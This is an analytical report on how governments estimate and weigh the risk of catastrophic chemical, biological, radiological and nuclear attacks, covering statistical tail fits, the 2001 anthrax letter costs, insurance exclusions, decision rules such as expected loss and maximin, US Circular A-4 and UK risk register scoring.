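In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical outlier. They took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 and removed the New York attack, which they counted as 2,749 deaths. The largest remaining attack had killed about 500 people. A power law with α = 2.4 ± 0.1 fitted the attacks that killed at least ten people well.

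Refitting the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, to allow for chance variation, gave a probability of about one in 37,000 that any given deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly was 30%. Letting the minimum size vary as well raised the figure to 35%. Two other curves with thinner tails gave 19% and 11%. It was not possible to tell from the data which curve was right, so the published estimate is 11–35%. On any of these curves, an attack more than five times as deadly as the next largest was unsurprising. A planner who had assumed that no attack could be worse than the worst so far would have badly underestimated the possible death toll.

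There is little reason to think the power law still holds for a CBRN attack that kills a million people, which is more than 300 times the largest toll in the data. The database consists mostly of attacks with guns and explosives, which, unlike a contagious disease, could not kill that many people in a single event. If the power law did hold, with α = 2.4, about one in ten million of the attacks that kill at least ten people would be that large. Moving α by its stated uncertainty of 0.1 in either direction changes the answer to one in three million or one in 32 million. Clauset and Woodard found fatter tails for unconventional weapons, but noted that chemical and biological attacks had been rare at every size, which outweighed the effect of the fatter tails.

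Critics also challenged their assumptions. Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* for the journal that published the paper, reports that commentators questioned how to model rare events and whether attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), one of the published responses, raises the problem of predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard accepted that their assumption of a stable process was unlikely to hold in the long term, but argued that the data justified it at a global scale over decades. The assumption looks weaker for CBRN attacks, because a handful of groups carried out so many of them.

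### The epidemic record

Natural epidemics are a closer comparison for a contagious weapon. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, 64 times as high.

For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, their estimated tail parameter ξ is 1.62, which is equivalent to α ≈ 1.6 (α = 1 + 1/ξ). This is well within the range where the average would be infinite if death tolls had no upper limit. Since no epidemic can kill more people than exist, they capped the toll at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. A simple power law with the same exponent, threshold and cap would put about three-quarters of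 the expected deaths in epidemics that kill more than 200 million people, which is more than any epidemic in the record killed.

The exponent α is very uncertain. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives α a rough 95% range of 1.4 to 2.7. At the top of that range, the average is finite even without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that ancient death counts are often anecdotal. They tested the effect of errors in the counts by randomly changing each toll by up to 20%, and the tail stayed fat, but 20% seems too small an allowance for error in the death toll of an ancient plague.

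Corral (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* and found that a log-normal curve, whose average is always finite, fitted them equally well. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics, with more than about 350,000 deaths each. Its exponent also kept rising as he raised the minimum epidemic size, as expected if the true curve were log-normal. He judged the evidence for a power law inconclusive.

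This is a good objection to the claim of an infinite average, but it makes little difference to a planner. If Corral's fitted curve has the same cap of 7.7 billion, the average epidemic kills about 11 million people, more than twice the historical average. About 70% of the expected deaths still come from epidemics that kill more than 200 million people, which are larger than any yet seen.

Applying either curve to a deliberate attack is much harder to justify. The data come from natural diseases, many of which struck before people had vaccines, antibiotics or any understanding of infection. Modern medicine might make the worst outcomes less likely, while air travel might make them more likely. A deliberately released disease could also spread more or less easily than a natural one. The epidemic record shows that contagious disease can kill enormous numbers of people, but it is no basis for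 estimating how likely an attacker is to start such an epidemic.

### Costs beyond the deaths

Even an accurate death toll can leave out most of the damage. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to GAO's *U.S. Postal Service*, a report by Congress's audit office. The Postal Service closed two mail-processing centres. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples and that thousands of congressional workers took antibiotics for weeks.

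Researchers at Concordia University estimated that making buildings safe cost $320 million. This covered testing at 26 sites and cleaning at seven, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012). A separate study, *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Zacchia and Schmitt, 2018), estimated medical costs of about $177 million. The largest share came from people who sought preventive treatment without any sign that they had been exposed.

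Together these costs come to nearly $500 million, or about $100 million per death, not including lost business and disrupted mail. A government that counted only deaths and valued each life at $10 million would have estimated the damage at $50 million, about a tenth of that total.

Cleaning was expensive partly because nobody could say when a building was clean enough. The National Research Council's *Reopening Public Facilities After a Biological Attack* (2005) found no documented threshold below which anthrax contamination would have no health effects. Officials also needed the public to accept their decision to reopen, and scientific competence alone could not guarantee that. Costs like these depend on how much space is contaminated and how frightened people are, and they can be high even if nobody dies.

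### Why insurers exclude these losses

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious fire in a given year. It can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely get more than twenty. Now suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that would contaminate all 10,000 buildings. The expected number of claims from the attack is also ten a year, but the insurer would get none in almost every year and then 10,000 at once, so it would need enough capital to pay all of them.

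Most property and casualty policies exclude CBRN losses or strictly limit them, according to *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), a joint report by the Geneva Association (an insurance industry body) and the International Forum of Terrorism Risk (Re)Insurance Pools. Apart from the problem of many claims arriving at once, insurers struggle to set a price because the likelihood of an attack is so uncertain and because clean-up costs depend on government decisions and on specialists who may be in short supply.

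The report also describes estimates for particular scenarios. A dirty bomb in central Paris would cause insured losses of about €10.7 billion, not counting deaths or injuries, and the French state and its public reinsurer would pay just over half. The US Treasury modelled two attacks on an American nuclear power station. One that damaged a reactor but released little radiation would cost $4.6 billion, 25% of it uninsured. One that caused a major release would cost $245.9 billion, of which private insurers and reinsurers would cover 0.4% and 92% would be uninsured unless Congress agreed to pay.

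The insurers' reluctance is evidence that the losses could exceed their capital and that they can't price cover with any confidence, but not that an attack is likely. Governments become the insurers of last resort for many of these losses, whether or not they have planned for it.

### Do official scenarios exaggerate?

Official scenarios may inflate the toll by assuming a competent attacker and a failed response, but real attackers have often been clumsy. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP attribute the relatively low number of casualties in the Tokyo subway attack to poor-quality sarin, ineffective use of it and an effective response by the Japanese authorities. They warn modellers against "excessive pessimism", because anyone can invent a scenario with catastrophic losses, and it is hard to know how much weight to give one that is extremely unlikely. They recommend peer review and scenarios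 of different sizes.

The objection is right about a common mistake, which is to multiply the chance of any attack by the death toll of the worst one. If 90% of attacks killed ten people, 9% killed 1,000 and 1% killed 100,000, the average toll would be 1,099. A planner who assumed 100,000 deaths every time would overstate that average by a factor of 91. But dismissing the worst 1% as implausible would reduce the average to 100, which is too low by a factor of 11.

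For biological and chemical attacks, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* counts only successful releases. This raises the estimated death toll per attack, but it doesn't exaggerate the expected loss, because the estimates of how often attacks occur also count only successful releases.

Assuming a competent attacker can be reasonable because a few capable groups may account for most of the successful attacks, so a scenario based on a typical group could miss most of the expected deaths. Assuming that the response fails can also be reasonable, since rare failures may account for most of the deaths.

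The share of expected deaths that a planner misses by ignoring extreme events depends on how quickly the probability of larger events falls. For a power law with α = 2.4, like the one for terrorist attacks, ignoring every event more than 1,000 times the minimum size removes 6% of the expected deaths. With α = 2.1, it removes half. On the capped curves for epidemics, ignoring everything above 200 million deaths removes around 70% or more. There is therefore a strong case for keeping extreme scenarios for contagious agents, but a much weaker one for weapons whose harm stays local. Yet UKHSA, which assesses mostly infectious diseases, discards the extreme versions of each risk. It also leaves out "Disease X", a hypothetical new pathogen, because it considers its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat.

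Cirillo and Taleb argue that governments should plan for extremes directly instead of relying on point estimates and scenarios. They cite the Netherlands, where engineers decided how high to build the dykes using statistics on the highest sea levels, not the average ones. Nobody has data on deliberate epidemics comparable to the flood measurements those engineers used, so a planner who follows this advice still has to decide how far to trust a curve fitted to other data.

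## Rules for weighing a small chance against a very large loss

Two officials can agree on how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill, but disagree about how much to spend on preventing it, because they may combine the two numbers by different rules. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 300 road deaths a year. The second would eliminate a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Economists, lawyers and politicians have proposed rules that give different answers, and each rule works badly in some cases.

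### Expected loss

The simplest rule ranks threats by expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the deaths it would cause. For example, a government might have to choose between a road safety programme that would save between 100 and 1,000 lives a year and a programme that would prevent an attack capable of killing one million people. If the yearly chance of the attack is one in 10,000, its expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so the rule favours road safety. If the chance were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year and the rule would favour preventing the attack.

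In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner made a well-known case for applying this arithmetic to disasters and argued that governments were neglecting the largest ones. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) collects several explanations for the neglect. People tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. Whoever pays for prevention gets only part of the benefit, so everyone would rather someone else paid. Voters don't reward politicians for spending money today on a disaster that may be fifty years away. None of these reasons depends on how large the danger is, and officials who have to write down p × C will at least notice what they are leaving out.

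A government that faces many independent risks will lose the fewest people on average if it always minimises expected deaths. That average is a weaker reason to follow the rule when the decision concerns a single rare attack. At one in 1,000 a year, the attack will probably not happen even in a century, and a government that chose the second programme would then have failed to save 30,000 people on the roads without preventing any deaths from an attack. A defender of the rule would reply that most fire insurance policies never pay out either, but are still worth buying.

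When the government compares lives with money, the ranking also depends on the dollar value it puts on a life. Posner's "minimum estimate" for the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion, or roughly $100,000 for each person then alive. At $10 million a life, the estimate would be about a hundred times larger, and so would the amount worth paying to reduce the risk.

### Extra weight for catastrophe

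A million deaths in one attack count the same in an expected-loss calculation as a thousand accidents that kill 1,000 people each. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it can be reasonable to treat the single attack as worse. The modest version of his "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", from *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), only requires regulators to count the whole expected loss, including the harm that panic and disruption cause afterwards. A stronger version calls for more precaution than the expected loss alone would justify, much as homeowners pay more for insurance than they expect to claim because losing the house would ruin them.

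The best argument for a margin is that a very large loss can destroy the means of recovery. A city that loses 1,000 people still has hospitals, power engineers and neighbouring cities to help. A country that loses a tenth of its population in a few months may not be able to keep its water clean or distribute food, which would kill more people.

A government can give large death tolls more than proportional weight by raising the number of deaths to a power, a, that is slightly greater than 1. In the example, road safety still ranks higher if a is 1.1, but the attack programme ranks higher if a is 1.2. A government could not determine from data which value is right. Adding weight can also count some deaths twice. For example, the estimate of a million deaths may already include people who die because the hospitals have collapsed, in which case a further margin for collapsed hospitals would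 count them again.

Sunstein treats irreversible harm as a separate reason for caution, and irreversibility can justify waiting even when such harm is given no extra weight. Suppose a laboratory has a result that would save ten lives if it is safe to publish, but there is a 5% chance that publishing it would help an attacker kill 100 people. Publishing now saves 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 lives on average, so it is better than never publishing. But suppose a year's study would settle whether the result is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the lives saved from ten to nine. Waiting then saves 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 lives on average. Waiting is better because publication can't be undone, while the laboratory can still publish later if the study shows the result is safe.

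Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the result were a vaccine design and an epidemic had already begun, people whom the vaccine might have saved would die during the year of study. As Phillips-Robins reports, Sunstein himself has pointed out that a general instruction to be careful does not identify which option is the careful one. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, and missile defence might make a nuclear war less deadly or might help provoke one.

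### Looking only at the worst case

Maximin ignores probabilities. The decision maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, maximin selects the programme that eliminates the attack, and would do so even if the yearly chance of the attack were one in a billion and its expected toll were one death every thousand years.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made famous the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst outcome. Rawls thought the rule suited only unusual situations. Roughly, the chooser must have no good basis for probabilities, must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and must face alternatives with intolerable outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that a precautionary principle is defensible under the same conditions. An experiment that would satisfy mild curiosity but might start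 an epidemic of unknown size would meet them, and few people would object to banning it. Most security decisions don't meet the second condition, because the money could save people elsewhere.

Maximin can give absurd results outside those conditions. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug because the worst case is millions of injured patients, and would reject almost any other drug for the same reason.

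His more practical objection is that no real policy removes the worst case. Suppose the second programme would eliminate 99.9% of the chance of an attack instead of all of it. An attack would then be possible under either programme, and the worst case would be 1,000,000 deaths with the road programme and 1,000,300 without it. A planner following maximin would therefore switch to road safety because of an immaterial change in the second programme. Some defenders apply the rule only to threats above a minimum level of plausibility, but Phillips-Robins notes that a planner can't set that level without estimating probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

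### The one percent doctrine and Iraq

The journalist Ron Suskind attributes a different rule to Dick Cheney, the US vice-president from 2001 to 2009. According to Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney learned in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders, and said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

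Cheney's doctrine of treating a 1% chance as a certainty has some appeal in the case he was discussing, because proof of a nuclear plot may arrive only when the bomb goes off, and the first steps in an investigation are cheap. But an expected-loss calculation already justifies those steps. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion, which easily justifies spending $10 million on questioning scientists and tracing money. The doctrine changes the decision only when the response is expensive, and in those cases it overstates the benefit a hundredfold. Taken literally, it would justify spending up to $1 trillion to remove an expected loss of $10 billion.

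Suskind presents the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 as a product of this thinking. The US government justified the war largely by claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the war had cost the United States about $815 billion by 2014. About 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died. If the chance of the threat was 1%, the financial cost alone would have been justified only if the war prevented a loss of more than $81 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy at the time.

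The doctrine also leaves out the dangers of the response. There was surely at least a 1% chance that the war would make terrorism with these weapons more likely, so by the same logic officials should have treated that as a certainty. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State both grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion, and Binder links them to two of the three main surges in CBRN attacks since 1990.

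Iraq is not a clean test, though. Officials claimed in public to be nearly certain, and the US intelligence agencies' estimate of October 2002 expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. If the true probability had been 90%, the case for war would have been much stronger under any rule, so much of the blame belongs to the estimate. Still, a rule that calls for the same response at 1% and at 90% gives officials little reason to find out which figure is right. (AI companies that add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability also act on a possibility, but their response costs far less than a war.)

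### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which expected loss itself seems to demand unlimited caution. His "dismal theorem", which he published in 2009 in a paper on climate change, concerns how much a society should give up today to have slightly more in the future. Let C be future consumption, meaning everything people have to live on, and let f(C) be its probability density. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones, and often write its value as C^(−η), where a larger η means that the value rises faster as people become poorer. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected value of one extra unit is infinite:

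E[C^(−η)] = ∫ C^(−η) f(C) dC = ∞

As C falls towards zero, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit, so the result depends on how quickly the probability of such a collapse falls in comparison. If η = 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the last, it adds a tenth as much to the total as the one before, and the total is finite. If each further fall is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

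Weitzman thought a fat tail of this sort was hard to avoid. A few decades of data cannot show exactly how widely outcomes vary, and averaging over the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under any single thin-tailed curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem with the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it exceeds five degrees. On a normal curve, there is then little chance of more than about six degrees, while on a fat-tailed curve with the same 5%, the chance of more than ten degrees exceeds 1%. Under the usual assumptions about consumption, a tail like this can imply that society should give up almost all its income to avoid the catastrophe.

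William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be very fat, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, but they accept such a chance when they cross roads and drive cars. Nordhaus also ran extreme assumptions through his own climate model and found that a catastrophe required several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence came in.

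Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. Nobody can lose more than everything, so extinction sets a floor under C. A floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets it. In the example with tenfold falls, if the floor is a thousandth of today's consumption, the three steps down contribute 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110. If the floor is a ten-thousandth, the total is 11,110, about ten times as large, and no experiment could justify one choice over the other. Phillips-Robins sensibly concludes that such results can indicate a direction for policy, but that nobody should take the exact figures literally. The curves for epidemic deaths have a similar weakness, since their averages depend on a cap at the world's population.

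### When the calculation may be wrong

The opposite problem arises when an expert calculates that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of catastrophe given that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that a planner needs is

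P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A planner thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Multiplying the planner's two figures gives a one-in-a-million chance that the report is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

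A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts make mistakes even when they know lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

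Their main case is the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found that the study had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Some physicists have given much lower probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40). No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability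 that low on its own.

The same correction applies to the sceptics' estimate that a 20-step nuclear plot has a one-in-a-million chance of success. That chance rises to one in 315 if the plotters get a second try at each step. A planner who is 99% sure that they get no second tries should put the chance at about one in 31,000, more than 30 times the sceptics' figure. A similar correction would barely change Bunn's estimate of 5.6% per attempt, because that risk is already large.

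The weak point of the method is that it depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede nobody really knows. A flawed proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original, at one in a trillion per year. But a planner needs only a rough figure for P(X | not A) to see that one in a billion is too confident. Ord and colleagues also apply the test to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and planners should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

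One remedy is to find a second, independent argument for safety. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. The later safety study for the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments in this way. Security analysts can do this less often because their estimates tend to rest on the same few attacks and groups.

### Vivid threats and far-fetched ones

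People react strongly to a frightening outcome almost regardless of its probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment that Rottenstreich and Hsee published in 2001, participants said how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the amount by less than half.

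If voters feel about anthrax as these participants felt about the shock, politicians will face pressure to overspend on protection against it. This is a good objection to the one percent doctrine and maximin, which make ignoring probability a policy, but a poor one to expected loss, which requires the analyst to use the probability. Officials can also give small probabilities too little weight. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round a small, uncertain risk of disaster down to zero.

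Expected loss works less well for speculative extremes. If extinction is bad enough, a programme with any chance of preventing it will outrank one that reliably saves thousands of people from air pollution. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the version called Pascal's mugging, someone merely suggests that an action might destroy humanity, and the loss would be so large that it outweighs every other consideration, even if it is very unlikely.

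It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Most people would give up a programme that is certain to save one life for one with a 90% chance of saving ten. If each further trade also cuts the chance of success by a tenth and multiplies the lives saved by ten, the chance of success after 200 trades is less than one in a billion. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to reject at least one of the trades, although each looked worthwhile.

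Phillips-Robins offers a partial solution. A claim that a policy will save ten lives is ordinary, but a claim that it will save ten billion is usually a mistake, so analysts should believe it less. If every tenfold increase in the claimed benefit makes the claim 100 times less credible, larger claims have smaller expected values. This rule works well for a stranger's wild story but less well for a warning about epidemics, because natural diseases have killed tens of millions of people and a large predicted toll therefore doesn't suggest a mistake. For a deliberate epidemic, the uncertainty is about whether anyone will manage to start one.

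### Can anyone put a number on it?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think that describing pandemics, nuclear annihilation or domination by robots in terms of probabilities misleads people, and that we can "talk only in terms of stories". Decision theorists use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can give numerical probabilities. The idea goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. If a terrorist nuclear attack belongs in the same category, then p × C is meaningless because nobody can give a value for p. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis.

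Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as an incoherent idea for policymakers. He relies on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as though they had probabilities, whether or not they admit it. New Yorkers may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a subway bombing tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, which they wouldn't do if they thought the danger was serious. A government can't avoid judging the risk either, because doing nothing is also a policy.

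Phillips-Robins also cites the Dutch book argument, which shows that people whose implied probabilities are inconsistent can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone sells two tickets, one for 30 cents that pays $1 if an attack happens this year and one for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. A buyer can get both for 90 cents and is sure to collect $1. To avoid such losses, the seller has to set prices that add up to $1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. Critics reply that a sensible person can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a government can't refuse, since society bears the loss if the policy is wrong.

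Friedman's argument proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. Suppose taking the subway is worth $20 more to a commuter than staying at home, and she values her life at $10 million. If she takes the subway, she must put the chance of dying below two in a million. Her choice doesn't show whether she thinks it is one in a million or one in a billion, and she may have no view about that. Choices show only that someone puts a probability above or below some threshold, and Kay and King could accept this without agreeing that a precise figure exists. They are right to distrust a planner who claims to know that the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 3.4%, but a government can't use stories alone to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

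Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies begin with quantified costs and benefits and, where the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, also give a plausible case in words. For example, an agency that wanted to restrict a laboratory technique would have to explain how an attacker could use it and why the restriction would stop them. This requirement would catch many far-fetched proposals, because their proponents could not describe a believable route to the disaster. It might also favour threats that make a good story, so agencies would still need the numbers.

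### Where Circular A-4 stands

In the United States, this argument applies in practice to Circular A-4, the guidance that tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of new regulations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a much longer version in November 2023. While OMB was consulting on the new version, LawAI, a research institute on law and artificial intelligence, asked OMB to cover catastrophic and existential risks and to add more on irreversible outcomes and model errors.

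On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which orders OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and bring back the previous one. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 2003 version is now in force. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thinks the old guidance is still useful but that OMB could have improved it (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026). Legal Planet is more critical of the old guidance and calls its treatment of catastrophes vague.

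The change matters most for disasters that may be decades away, because it affects the discount rate, which analysts use to convert future losses into present values. Cordes gives the default rate in the 2003 version as 7%, and the draft of the 2023 version proposed 1.7%. Preventing a $1 trillion loss that is certain to occur in fifty years is worth $34 billion today at 7% and $430 billion at 1.7%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has already told its staff to use a discount rate that follows the reinstated guidance.

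In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, Clark (2025) confirms that agencies may still issue a regulation only if they have reasonably determined that its benefits justify its costs. The order also generally requires an agency to find ten existing regulations to repeal for each significant new one that imposes costs, and the savings must cover the new costs. A rule requiring laboratories to lock up dangerous samples could therefore have large expected benefits and still be blocked because the agency couldn't find ten others to repeal. The order exempts regulations that concern national or homeland security, but Clark reads the exemption narrowly. Security must be the main benefit, and OMB and the agency must also agree either that there is good cause to skip the usual public consultation or, for guidance and similar documents, that applying the order would be impracticable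 or against the public interest.

Circular A-4 covers only formal rulemaking. Decisions to buy vaccines or fund radiation detectors go through the budget, which means much CBRN defence spending never undergoes this test.

### The break-even test

The reinstated Circular does suggest a way to proceed when an important number is missing, which is to ask how large it would have to be for the regulation to be worthwhile. John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart apply this idea to counterterrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). Let K be the yearly cost of a safeguard, L the loss from a successful attack and r the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes. If the yearly chance of an attack without the safeguard is p, the expected yearly benefit is p × L × r. Setting this equal to K gives the break-even probability:

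p* = K / (L × r)

A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion attack breaks even at

p* = $1 billion / ($1 trillion × 0.1) = 1% a year

The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the attack is above 1%. Nobody has to say exactly what the chance is. For the same $1 billion, other losses and reductions give these break-even probabilities:

| Loss from an attack | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
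| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Posner had earlier proposed a similar calculation in reverse. He divided what the government was spending to prevent a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. If that probability is far below experts' estimates, the government is probably spending too little.

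Mueller and Stewart used the test to argue that the United States was spending too much. They estimated that homeland security spending had risen by about $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 2001, and assumed that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. For attacks causing $100 million in damage each, such as a car bomb in Times Square, the extra spending would break even only if there would otherwise have been 1,667 a year, or more than four a day. This result depends heavily on the size of the attack. For a $5 trillion loss, the same spending breaks even at an annual probability of 3.3%, just below Bunn's 3.4% for nuclear terrorism. Since most of the money went on protection against ordinary bombs and hijackings, the smaller attack is probably the fairer comparison for the programme as a whole.

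The test is most useful when all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of the break-even probability. For nuclear terrorism, the estimates that Bunn reported range from 1% to 50% over ten years, or 0.1% to 6.7% a year. A safeguard that breaks even at 1% a year is therefore worth buying on the highest estimate but not on the lowest. If it breaks even at 0.01% a year, it is worth buying on any estimate in the range, and the government doesn't have to decide which one is right.

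People who want to give catastrophes extra weight can use the same formula. If they count each dollar of catastrophic loss three times, the 1% threshold falls to 0.33%. Benefits that don't depend on an attack also lower the threshold. If a $1 billion disease surveillance system saves $400 million a year in ordinary outbreaks, protection against attacks has to justify only the remaining $600 million, so the threshold falls to 0.6%.

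The number most likely to mislead is r, the fraction of a rare risk that a safeguard removes, because it is hard to measure and the agency that wants the money often supplies the estimate. If attackers cancel a third of the expected reduction by switching to another route, r falls from 10% to 6.7% and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 1.5%. Safeguards can also overlap. Suppose a government buys ten that each cost $1 billion and remove 10% of the remaining risk. The first breaks even at 1%. When the government considers the tenth, only 39% of the original risk remains, so that safeguard removes 3.9% of the original risk and breaks even at 2.6%. If agencies test each safeguard as though it were the only one, all ten could pass at a probability of 1.5%, even though the government should have stopped after the fourth or fifth.

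## How national risk assessments rank these weapons, and where AI is placed

A break-even test applies to one safeguard at a time, but a government also has to decide which threats to prepare for. National risk assessments help by scoring dangers as different as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on the same scales. The United Kingdom publishes its scores for CBRN attacks. The United States splits its assessment across several documents and keeps some of the figures secret.

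### How the UK scores a threat

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and covers 89 risks. The *National Risk Register 2026* replaced it on 14 July 2026 and covers 95, including eight linked scenarios.

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department. The owner starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event after officials discard highly unlikely ones. Several groups of specialists from inside and outside government challenge the work, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Once officials agree on the scenario, the department enters the scenario's likelihood and impacts in a spreadsheet.

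Officials use data and models to estimate the chance that an accident or natural hazard scenario happens at least once in five years. For terrorism and other malicious threats, the period is two years, because such threats can change much faster. Officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then turn the result into a percentage, though the register gives no formula for doing so.

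The percentage then becomes a score from 1 to 5. The scale is logarithmic, since each boundary is five times the one below it. Because the two kinds of threat have different periods, the same score implies different yearly chances:

| Likelihood score | Chance over the period | Yearly chance, malicious threats | Yearly chance, other risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | over 25% | over 13.4% | over 5.6% |
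| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.04% |

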